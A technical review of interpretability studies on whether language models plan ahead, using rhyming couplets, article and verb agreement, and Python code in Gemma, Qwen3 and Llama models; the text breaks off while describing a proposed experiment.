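Maar and colleagues examined the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B to find out how the rhyme influences the middle of the line. They steered it at the line break in layer 27 and looked at places in the second line where this strongly changed the next word. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, read information from the direction of the steering vector. The researchers then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

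The table shows four couplets. Each number is the logit of the steered ending's first word minus the logit of the original ending's first word, so it is positive when the model favours the steered ending. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

| First line ends in | Original / steered ending | No steering | Steering | Two heads patched | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
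| brick | every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| height | day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

The last column gives how much of the effect of steering the two heads reproduce. For "brick", this is

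$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)}=\frac{7.21}{8.08}\approx 0.89$$

In the fourth couplet, patching the heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the original ending remained the most likely. Patching feed-forward layers 30 to 39 recovered almost all of it, which suggests that these layers convert the heads' output into higher probabilities for particular words.

Throughout the second line, the two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But their output substantially affects the next word only at some positions, usually near the end of the line. In the table, the first word that steering changes comes one to four words before the rhyme. This is backward planning over a phrase, since "sun" already depends on the rhyme with "rain". The four couplets can't show how common such planning is, because the researchers selected places where steering had a large effect.

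### Late lookup in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in Qwen3 that also acts late in the line. They had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of them. Five smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then wrote a second line for each, always taking the most likely token. The 14-billion model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. For example, it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit".

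They then built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, working back from the rhyming word. In the larger models, the graphs revealed a sequence of steps. For a first line ending in "stayed" and a second ending in "where the shadows laid", the 14-billion model works as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, it activates features for the sound of "-ayed" and others that mark the end of a line of verse.
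2. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line" become active.
4. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features serve as a marker.
5. Attention brings the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes "laid".

This late lookup also helps explain how a model determines when to rhyme, which the graph of Claude's couplet did not explain. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the features directly. When they multiplied the near-end features by five early in the line, models above the smallest size rhymed more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the same features, or the end-of-line features in the first line, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always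 rhymed before. The text remained fluent, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models.

They also found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when the near-end features were suppressed. Redirecting these heads' attention from there to the start of the text also reduced rhyming, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did. Other heads or routes must therefore also contribute to the rhyming.

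Late lookup is close to improvisation but leaves some room for planning. The near-end features are typically active two to four tokens before a line break. A model that retrieves "-ayed" three tokens before the end can still choose those three tokens to fit that sound, though it can't use the sound to shape the first half of the line.

### Whether the new line suits the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen next tried to replace the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced an exact rhyme with the new sound in up to 40% of cases, and matched at least its vowel in up to 60%. This success is moderate, since the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes exactly only 60% of the time. The researchers' automatic search also missed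 some rhyme features. Qwen3 often represents a rhyme's vowel and final consonant with separate features, so the intervention may sometimes have changed only part of the sound.

The words before the rhyme changed as well. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest, steered lines departed from the original earlier than lines that differed only because of random sampling. To test whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards that rhyme. They kept the first line the same. If the changed words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the steered line.

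The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, even though they had written one of them for the old rhyme, so the words leading up to the rhyme hardly mattered. When the researchers stopped steering but kept the steered line, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They did so nearly 100% of the time from the original line, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets where the model had rhymed successfully. The researchers conclude that the models plan forward but lack strong backward planning.

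The result doesn't rule out weak backward planning. The steered lines apparently include those where steering failed to produce the new rhyme, which would dilute any difference. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the differences between the two lines were small but in the direction expected from planning.

In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contain a more specific sign of planning, a feature that promotes one particular word and is active before that word is due. For example, a "say night" feature becomes active before "in the night". To test these features outside verse, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. In one continuation, "saw a cat and started to follow it" became "saw a cat in the night". When they strengthened a "dream" feature, models wrote phrases such as "recurring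 dream" and "American dream".

The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to the target. Larger models succeeded more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that the feature promotes familiar phrases that end in the target word. This would count as backward planning under their definition, because the feature causes the model to write "in the", which makes "night" more likely. But the planning would reach back only two or three words, and only where a familiar phrase exists.

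### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui wanted to find where the rhyme information is located and whether it moves during the forward pass. They first used probes to predict later tokens. On general text, a probe's accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than predicting from word frequencies. They then had each model finish the second line of couplets by Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 1,000 couplets to train the probe and 200 to test it. The probe had to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break, and it did far better than it had at that distance in general text.

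One weakness of this control is that the first line already gives the rhyming word's sound, which makes it easier to predict than an arbitrary word eight tokens away. A comparison between positions within the same couplets is more informative. In the largest model of each family, probes at the rhyme word and the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the second line or later, even though the later positions can access the same text. The advantage of the line break over the next token grew from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

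For patching, the researchers used five pairs of first lines, which end in doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. Most pairs have similar meanings but different sounds, so a change of subject is less likely to explain a change of rhyme. The prompts fix the first three words of the second line. The researchers patched one layer and position at a time and sampled 20 completions per pair. In one case, the original first line ended in "doom", but the patched model wrote "suddenly they heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

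In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked well in the lower layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the line break began to work. Its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. In the lower layers, a patched rhyme word can still affect the line break because attention has not yet copied its sound there. Above layer 30, the copy already exists and later tokens rely on it, so patching the rhyme word has little effect.

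No other model showed this. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching worked at the rhyme word across the layers but had almost no effect at the line break. Patching all layers at once at the line break produced the new rhyme in 67% of cases for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% for the other 13 models. Yet probes could read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. This is among the clearest examples of information that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use.

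The researchers traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attends to the rhyme word, then tested the highest-ranking ones. They changed only the rhyme word's hidden state, recorded the heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Inserting the outputs of five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

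In a simpler version of the test, neither any single head nor the top three together had a measurable effect, so the heads seem to depend on one another or to compensate for one another. Adding more heads eventually made the result worse, with 32% for the top 15. Patching feed-forward layers at the line break had no effect. The heads therefore seem mostly to copy the rhyme sound to the line break, and these tests show no sign that the network computes a particular target word there.

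Patching alone can't show whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses this copy. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model helps answer this, because it removes information without inserting any. They blocked attention to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well with only one blocked, but its regeneration scores were highest when both were available. So the model seems to normally use both positions, and the line break helps but isn't essential.

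### Why the conclusions differ

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23, from four families, 1B to 32B | 5 from Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 14, from three families, 0.6B to 70B |
| Intervention | Add an average difference at one token | Strengthen and reverse rhyme features | Replace a hidden state |
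| Test of the words before the rhyme | Regenerate the ending without the first line | Compare the old and new lines as routes to the new rhyme | None |
| Main result | All models score above chance | The new line doesn't favour the new rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

Differences between models explain the disagreement about the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering there has a pronounced effect in only two model sizes, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, so their claim that Gemma-3-27B is unique applies only to the models they tested. The type of intervention matters little here. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering vectors, intervening at the line break again worked in Gemma-3-27B, with success rates of 85% to 95% in layers 30 to 40, and again failed in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

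It's unclear why only these Gemma models rely on the line break. Ma and Rui describe the handoff as an emergent result of scale and architecture, but scale alone can't explain it, because Gemma2 9B has the handoff while the larger Gemma3 12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Instruction tuning isn't the cause either, because steering at the line break also works in the base versions of both Gemma models. Tokenization also doesn't explain it. Gemma treats a comma and the following line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them, but steering works in the same models when the first line ends without a comma.

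The disagreement about backward planning comes mainly from the metrics. In the regeneration test, only the middle of the second line can indicate the rhyme, so even slight preparation is visible against a low chance level. In their Qwen3 test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, and both strongly influence the last word. Suppose that preparation raises the chance of the right rhyme from 2% to 10% when nothing else indicates it. The regeneration test would show a fivefold increase. In the Qwen3 test, where steering alone produces the new rhyme about 40% of the time, the same preparation might add a few percentage points and be indistinguishable from noise.

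Both results could therefore be correct for Qwen3, because the first test can detect whether any preparation exists, while the second measures how much it matters compared with the late lookup. In Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the lookup seems to account for most of the rhyming. Running both tests on the same lines would help, since the teams used different prompts and different definitions of a rhyme. Repeating the Qwen3 comparison of old and new lines in Gemma3 27B would be especially useful, because that model has the strongest evidence of an early plan among the open models.

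The teams also differ in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the rhyme word as evidence that the model represents a planned rhyme there. Ma and Rui describe the same dependence as conditioning on the rhyme word. Under a literal reading of their own definition, the rhyme word would also count as a causally active planning site, because replacing its hidden state changes the rhyme. Their emphasis on the line break still makes sense, since the rhyme word is part of the input and the model has to represent its sound whether or not it plans.

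### Editing the input or editing a plan

Steering at the rhyme word may therefore only edit the model's representation of the earlier text. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line would use the edited representation there and produce the new rhyme without planning.

The regeneration test partly answers this objection. A model that used the record only to choose the last word would write the rest of the line without regard to the rhyme, so its regeneration rate would be at chance. All 23 models scored above chance, so the rhyme influences earlier words in at least some lines. But this doesn't show that the plan exists at the rhyme word. The model could read the sound from the rhyme word halfway through the second line, then form a plan and use it for the last few words. The late lookup in Qwen3 would produce this pattern.

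The close match between steered and unsteered regeneration rates doesn't settle the matter either, because both explanations predict it. Maar and colleagues take it as evidence that they successfully manipulated the model's plan, but a model with an edited record of the rhyme should treat the new rhyme just as it would a real one, and prepare for it equally well or badly.

Steering doesn't fully remove the influence of shared meaning either, because an average over "night", "light" and "bright" may carry some meaning related to light and darkness. A vector towards *-ight* could then lead to "bathed in golden light" partly through its meaning, and the model would supply "light" again when the first line is hidden. The researchers reduced this risk by balancing the words in some of their training sets, but averaging can't remove a meaning that most words in a rhyme family share. Near-synonyms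 from the patching study could avoid this problem. One could patch "fear" into a line ending in "fright", hide the first line and test whether the rest of the new second line still leads to a rhyme with "fear". None of the three studies combined the two methods.

Steering at the line break avoids the most direct form of the objection, since a line break has no sound of its own and any rhyme information there was put there by the network. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at this position gave planning scores comparable to those at the rhyme word, although it was slightly less effective. But the information could still be a copy of the input that the model uses only at the end of the line. In one set of samples, Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, a testament to stick" without steering, and "And stood for years, a testament to yore" when steered at the line break towards *-ore*. Only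 the last word differs, as one would expect if the model were improvising.

One observation does suggest more than a passive copy of the previous line's sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was systematically active at the line break after the first line but not after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so a record of the last sound should appear at both breaks. The feature is active only where another rhyme is still to come, which fits a representation of the next line's ending better than a record of the previous one's. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no special activity at the line break, which is consistent with the failure of steering there.

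## Grammar and code: planning outside verse

In a couplet, the first line already contains the sound that the second has to end on, so it is hard to tell a plan from a record of the input. Agreement between words gives a cleaner test. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an". The right article depends only on the first sound of the next word, so it would be "an" for "accountant" but "a" for "bookkeeper". That word isn't in the text yet, so a model that reliably chooses correctly must have some information about the noun before it writes the article.

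This is the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows, and ordinary training directly rewards this kind of backward planning. If language models plan at all, we would expect planning to appear early here.

Choosing the right article doesn't prove that the model has already selected a specific word, though. "An accountant" and "an auditor" need the same article, so predicting only that the next word begins with a vowel would be enough to produce "an". Hanna and Ameisen therefore examined the models' features as well as their answers.

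### Three agreement tasks in Qwen3

They built three sets of prompts, each of which pushes the model towards a particular word that has to agree with the word before it:

| Task | Prompt | Expected continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
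| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") |

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions for the first and third tasks, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They put one completed example before each of these prompts, because otherwise the models didn't continue with an article. A program generated the prompts for the second task from ten animals and pairs of numbers between 1 and 9. Only eight of the 36 pairs leave a single animal, so "is" should be right in about 80 of the 360 prompts.

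A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the a/an prompts, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each word, which is how often the model wrote that word when it was correct. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an". Recall for "an" then rose smoothly with model size and passed 0.8 at 14 billion parameters. On the verb task, all the models handled "are" well. The two smallest failed on "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters made no mistakes.

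The small models have trouble with verbs even though they can do the arithmetic. Every model wrote the correct number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. The small models did so nearly every time even when given the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". So these models can work out the number by the time they have to write it, but the number doesn't influence their choice of verb one token earlier.

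Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, by contrast, became much less accurate after a wrong verb, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer. Larger models thus seem to connect the verb and the number more tightly in both directions. On the article task, all the models wrote the intended noun less often after the wrong article, although the best still did so in 30 to 40% of cases. An early expectation of the noun can apparently persist even after an article that doesn't fit it.

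### Features for the coming word

Hanna and Ameisen computed an attribution graph for every prompt. In a typical graph from the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model has written either the article or the noun. They activate features that promote tokens beginning with "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "an". On the verb task, features for the upcoming number "1" similarly activate features that promote "is". Number features are more common for answers from 1 to 3, either because the model represents small numbers differently or because the transcoders missed the features for other numbers.

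To test these features on all the prompts, the researchers identified them automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They then set the planning features to zero where a model had predicted the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had predicted the wrong one.

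On prompts that needed "an", setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it a lot. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a". The verb task gave the same pattern, with effects only where "is" was correct. This asymmetry makes sense if a model writes the common form by default and needs evidence about the coming word only to override that default. It also means a correct "a" is hardly evidence of planning. As a control, the researchers changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, and multiplying them didn't help.

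The multiplication also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail at the task. These models evidently have the connection from noun to article but don't always activate the noun strongly enough. Counts of active planning features support this: the two smallest models have few on any "an" prompt, the middle-sized models have many when they succeed and far fewer when they fail, and the 14-billion-parameter model has many in both cases. Planning on this task therefore seems to grow with scale partly because larger models represent the noun early more reliably.

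### Two simpler explanations

A feature for "accountant" might raise "an" without any intermediate step. A feature $s$ adds its activity $a_s$ times a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_s$ to the hidden state, and the model scores each token by comparing the final state with that token's output vector. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the feature's direct contribution to the score of "an" is

$$a_s\,(\mathbf{w}_s\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\text{an}})$$

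If $\mathbf{w}_s$ happens to point in a similar direction to $\mathbf{u}_{\text{an}}$, this contribution is positive. A second mechanism that promotes both articles after "is" would then be enough to produce the right answer.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only the planning features' direct contribution could vary. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, such as those that promote "an". In a separate test, they strengthened the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but rarely put "a" or "an" in front of it, which is hard to explain if the noun feature promotes the article by itself.

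Even if this objection had succeeded, it might not have weakened the case for planning much. A representation of "accountant" that directly made "an" more likely would still cause the model to write a suitable context for the noun, as the definition requires. The freezing test matters more as evidence about the mechanism, since it shows a chain of steps from the word to its article.

The other explanation is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, much as it might store a name that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then begin that unit and require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit that includes the verb is much less plausible. This reply works for verbs, but articles could still work differently.

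Made-up words are useful here because a model cannot have memorized which article goes with a word that was not in its training data. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three instruction-tuned models choose between "a" and "an". The models have 1 to 3 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Kim and Lee first trained a linear classifier on token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from the rest. They trained it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models. After they removed the classifier's direction $\mathbf{d}$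 from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

They then created 500 artificial embeddings that resemble those of real words, removed the part along $\mathbf{d}$ to get $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$, and added back a chosen amount:

$$\mathbf{z}(\alpha)=\tilde{\mathbf{z}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Each embedding stood for an unknown noun in a Chinese sentence, which the model had to translate into English starting from "I saw". As $\alpha$ moved from the average for consonant sounds to the average for vowel sounds, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an", though less strongly, a switch that a stored phrase can't explain.

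The noun was in the prompt, however, so the model only had to anticipate a word it had already been given. That may be why such small models succeed while Qwen3-1.7B never writes "an" after a description. Working out "accountant" from "someone who handles financial records" probably takes up layers that a small model needs for choosing the article. Kim and Lee also report that when the model chooses the article, its hidden state contains a prediction of the coming word, and that the model uses the predicted word's sound. This agrees with the chain of features in Qwen3, although the two teams used different methods and models.

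### Spanish genders and Chinese measure words

The Spanish task has almost the same format as the English one, but the results were much weaker. Recall for "el" was high but imperfect at every model size. Recall for "la" improved with scale but never exceeded 0.6, even though the two genders were nearly balanced. Zeroing or multiplying the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them on these prompts.

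The features that did appear often represented the English word. A feature for "octopus" can't determine the Spanish article by itself, because English nouns have no gender. The model would also need a link from that concept to "pulpo" or its gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may simply be less capable in Spanish. Even at 14 billion parameters, the model chooses "an" well but doesn't automatically use the same method to choose "la".

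Qwen3 should do better in Chinese. Chinese has little agreement of the European kind, but it needs a measure word between a number and its noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Fish, birds and paintings take different measure words. The researchers wrote ten prompts that each call for a different one. To try to swap these words between prompts, they weakened the planning features of one prompt and strengthened those of another. The output changed to the other prompt's measure word in 20% of cases for the least responsive model and 52.2% for the most responsive, and larger models generally switched more often.

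Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect, so in Chinese the noun's features seem to produce more of it directly. Features that promote measure words in general were common in the graphs, but features for one specific measure word were often missing. Hanna and Ameisen think the direct effect may be enough when a measure word is close in meaning to its noun. The figures are rough because they come from only ten prompts, but they extend the finding beyond English grammar.

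### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used the articles "a" and "an" to test whether their steering method works outside verse. They paired 10 nouns that begin with a vowel with 10 that don't, such as "elephant" with "whale" and "eye" with "heart". Steering in both directions gives 20 ordered pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute the steering vectors and another five for testing. For each pair, they also wrote seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Two worked examples, answered with "a bicycle" and "an airplane", led the models to include an article in their answers.

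The researchers tried steering at the question mark, the line break after it and the word before it, then kept the best position and layer for each model. The last word of the question usually worked best, but the question mark was best for Llama and Qwen models on the neutral questions. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made models produce "whale" more often. On questions written to suggest one noun, though, they still produced it far less often than when the question calls for "whale". In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant also increased the share of answers with "a" and reduced the share with "an", and steering the other way had the opposite effect.

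As with steering on the last word of a line of verse, the vector may only change how the model represents the input, in this case the question. That objection is weaker here because even if the model now answers a different question, it has to write the article before the noun, so it needs information about the noun at that point. The test can't establish that the answer was already planned by the end of the question.

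A bigger worry is that the vector might influence the article independently of the noun. Every question about a whale leads to "a whale", so the average difference between whale and elephant questions could make "a" more likely whatever the noun. A smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B helps to assess this. The researchers asked 80 questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". The correct number was 3 for half the questions and 1 for the other half. Without steering, the model got at least 97.5% of the verbs and numbers right.

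The researchers then steered at the question mark. On questions whose answer was 1, steering towards 3 made the model write "are" in 52.8% of cases, but it never wrote "3". Steering must have changed the verb largely independently of any plan for the number, as expected if the worry about articles is right. On questions whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%, so the verb and number changed together, but rarely. For the question about keys, the rates were 93% for "is" and 58% for "1". If that was one of the ten test questions whose answer was 3, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4%.

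Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed the number only by changing the verb. They wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never continued with "1". The number must therefore have changed for another reason, and they take this as suggestive evidence that the vector contains a planned answer. The check is persuasive for Gemma3 27B but would be less so for Qwen3-14B, which tends to write "1" after a wrong "is". The verb experiment gives some evidence of planning on a few questions. It is also a reason not to attribute every change of article in the larger experiment to a planned noun.

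### Planning and improvisation in code

Programs often require an early token that makes sense only because of a later one, such as an opening bracket that may commit the programmer to a formula. Nainani and colleagues looked for this planning in the 26-layer Gemma-2 2B, using the criteria described earlier. A component must represent a later token, and suppressing it must change the next token, change some of the text in between and remove the later token.

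Their components are the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the output of each feed-forward layer. A feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_f$ encodes the future token $y_m$ if that token is among the $K$ that the direction promotes most:

$$y_m\in\mathrm{top}_K(W_U\,\mathbf{d}_f)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and $K$ is 10 in their examples. Each layer has 16,384 features, so a text of 100 tokens gives about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip.) Testing each one would take far too long, so the researchers narrow the search in several steps:

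1. For a given next token, they find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all the others are set to zero.
2. They keep those that encode some future token, and group the ones that share a layer, a position and a target. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They suppress each group $S$ at several strengths by subtracting $\alpha\sum_{f\in S}\mathbf{d}_f$ from the hidden state, and see whether the text changes in the required way.
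4. For groups that pass, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the target.
5. They test the remaining features just before the target. Those that matter only there count as improvisation.

They first applied the procedure to the couplet about the carrot. Gemma-2 2B continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the criteria for planning at any point in the line. One set of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The line also looks improvised, since "crunchy" suggests a food, not a habit. Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented its rhyme at the line break in the same couplet, so models can produce acceptable rhymes in different ways. But this is a single couplet, and the criteria could miss a plan that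 represents only a sound, because they require a feature that points to the exact word.

For code, the researchers used Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of 974 short Python tasks with tests that the program has to pass. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B solves 120 of them, and the researchers analysed the first 60 of those. They describe three cases of planning:

| Task | Next token | Later target | When they suppress the target's features |
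|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | the comma in `sorted(marks,` | the `1` in `key=lambda x: x[1]` | The model closes the bracket and never sorts by the second value |
| Compute the *n*th tetrahedral number | the first bracket of the formula | the `2` in `(n + 2)` | The model writes an incorrect recursive function |
| Form the largest number from some digits | `digits` | `sort` in `digits.sort()` | The model searches for the largest single digit |

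The third case is the most convincing. The features for "sort" are active in layer 17 at the tab just before the first line of code, after the model has read the whole task. Writing "digits" first makes sense if the model is about to sort them. Without those features, it begins with a different variable.

In the tetrahedral case, the earliest feature is in the lowest layer at the word "find", in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At that point the model hasn't yet read what it has to find. Another of the 60 tasks also begins "Write a function to find" but then asks for tuples divisible by *k*. The hidden states at "find" are therefore identical in the two tasks and can't contain a plan for the factor $(n+2)$. Suppressing the feature changes the program, presumably because later positions read from "find", but it does so by affecting the model's general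 processing, not by removing a plan. The model may have formed a real plan later in the prompt, which the search missed because it looked for the earliest position.

This example shows a general weakness in the criteria. Digits and brackets occur in most programs, so among tens of thousands of features, many will have one of the program's later tokens in their top ten by coincidence. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge cases in which only one of the ten tokens was related to the task. The procedure also tries several strengths, so each group gets several chances to pass. Suppressing random groups of features of the same size would show how often a group passes by chance. Hanna and Ameisen ran such a control for their agreement tasks, but Nainani and colleagues report none.

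They do label the clearest failures "can't say" and exclude them. In one of these tasks, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks. In another, the target, "for", was already in the prompt.

Of the 60 tasks, the researchers labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They gave the other 36 neither label, so the study can't show how often Gemma-2 2B plans when it writes code. The two labels don't describe two kinds of task, because the researchers found that the model switched between planning and improvising within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next. They found no rule for when it switched.

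### What instruction tuning changes

The base version of Gemma-2 2B, which was not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the planning tasks may simply be harder, and a weaker model would then fail more of them whether or not it plans.

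Nainani and colleagues also found planning in the base model on many of the same tasks. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct one. On the task about digits, its target was "max", and it never sorted. They conclude that instruction tuning refines the choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan. Two examples are weak evidence for this, and the autoencoders add some uncertainty because they were trained on the base model but applied to both versions.

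The effect of instruction tuning in Qwen3 also seems to depend on the task. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, when "an" was correct, the base models chose it slightly more often than the tuned models did. On the verb task, only the tuned models reached high recall for "is", although the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since descriptions followed by an article are common in ordinary text, while tuning puts more weight on mathematics.

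### Separate circuits and short distances

In the successful cases in Qwen3, features for a planned word activate other features that prepare for it. These preparatory features differ from task to task. A feature that promotes "an" doesn't help the model choose "is" or a measure word, and none of these features helps bring a rhyme sound into the second line of a couplet. Maar and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma2 9B. The two attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question. A different head, in layer 39, seems to matter for question answering, and most of the activity is in the later layers.

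Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for some tasks before others, starting with those that are common, simple and important for reducing the training loss. Larger models have room for more of these planning mechanisms. Their results fit this conclusion well. The 14-billion-parameter model plans for "an", has trouble with "la", and makes little use of the coming rhyme when it writes the middle of a couplet.

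The planning distances are also short. In the agreement tasks, the planned word comes immediately after the word that depends on it. In the third coding example, "sort" is two tokens after "digits", and in the first, the "1" is eight tokens after the comma. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly found that when Llama and Qwen models generated random sequences, their hidden states predicted later tokens drastically less accurately as distance increased. That evidence is only observational, however, and preparing for a distant item is of little use when generating a random sequence.

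Teacher forcing may also do little to encourage planning over longer stretches, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning it does, so Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more. They didn't test this, and their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models can't show whether it's true, because the tuned models were trained on different data as well as with different methods.

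## Whether the objective in the prompt sets the plan

A description of an accountant's job makes the word "accountant" likely, so a model can prepare to write it without being told to. But people usually give a chatbot an explicit objective, such as a question to answer, a length to keep to or a result to bring about. Researchers have studied much less whether such an objective determines what the model plans for.

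### Implied targets, stated targets and stated goals

A prompt can give a plan its target in three ways:

| | Example | What the prompt contains | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied target | The first line of a couplet | A pattern that favours some endings | A target and the words leading to it |
| Stated target | "End the next line with *green*" | The target | The words leading to it |
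| Stated goal | "Get the gray block onto the black one" | The finished result | The steps |

A model doesn't need to follow instructions to pick up an implied target, because a model trained only to continue text can learn that couplets rhyme. Instruction-tuned models score better than base models on the rhyme tests of Maar and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the target came from an instruction.

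When the prompt states the target word, later hidden states can pick it up through attention, so an early representation of "green" may be just a copy of the instruction. The words before the target are more useful evidence, for example whether the model mentions a meadow so that the line can end on "green".

When the prompt states a goal but not the steps, the model has to work out the steps. If it represents the fourth step while writing the first, it can't have copied the fourth from the prompt, although the goal may make that step easy to guess.

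### A test that changes only the objective

Researchers could test whether the objective sets the plan by changing the objective and keeping the rest of the text the same. Suppose one prompt tells the model to end the next line with "green", and another tells it to end with "rabbit". Both then give the same first line, which ends in "light". The instruction has to come before that line so that it can affect the hidden state at the line break. The test has three parts:

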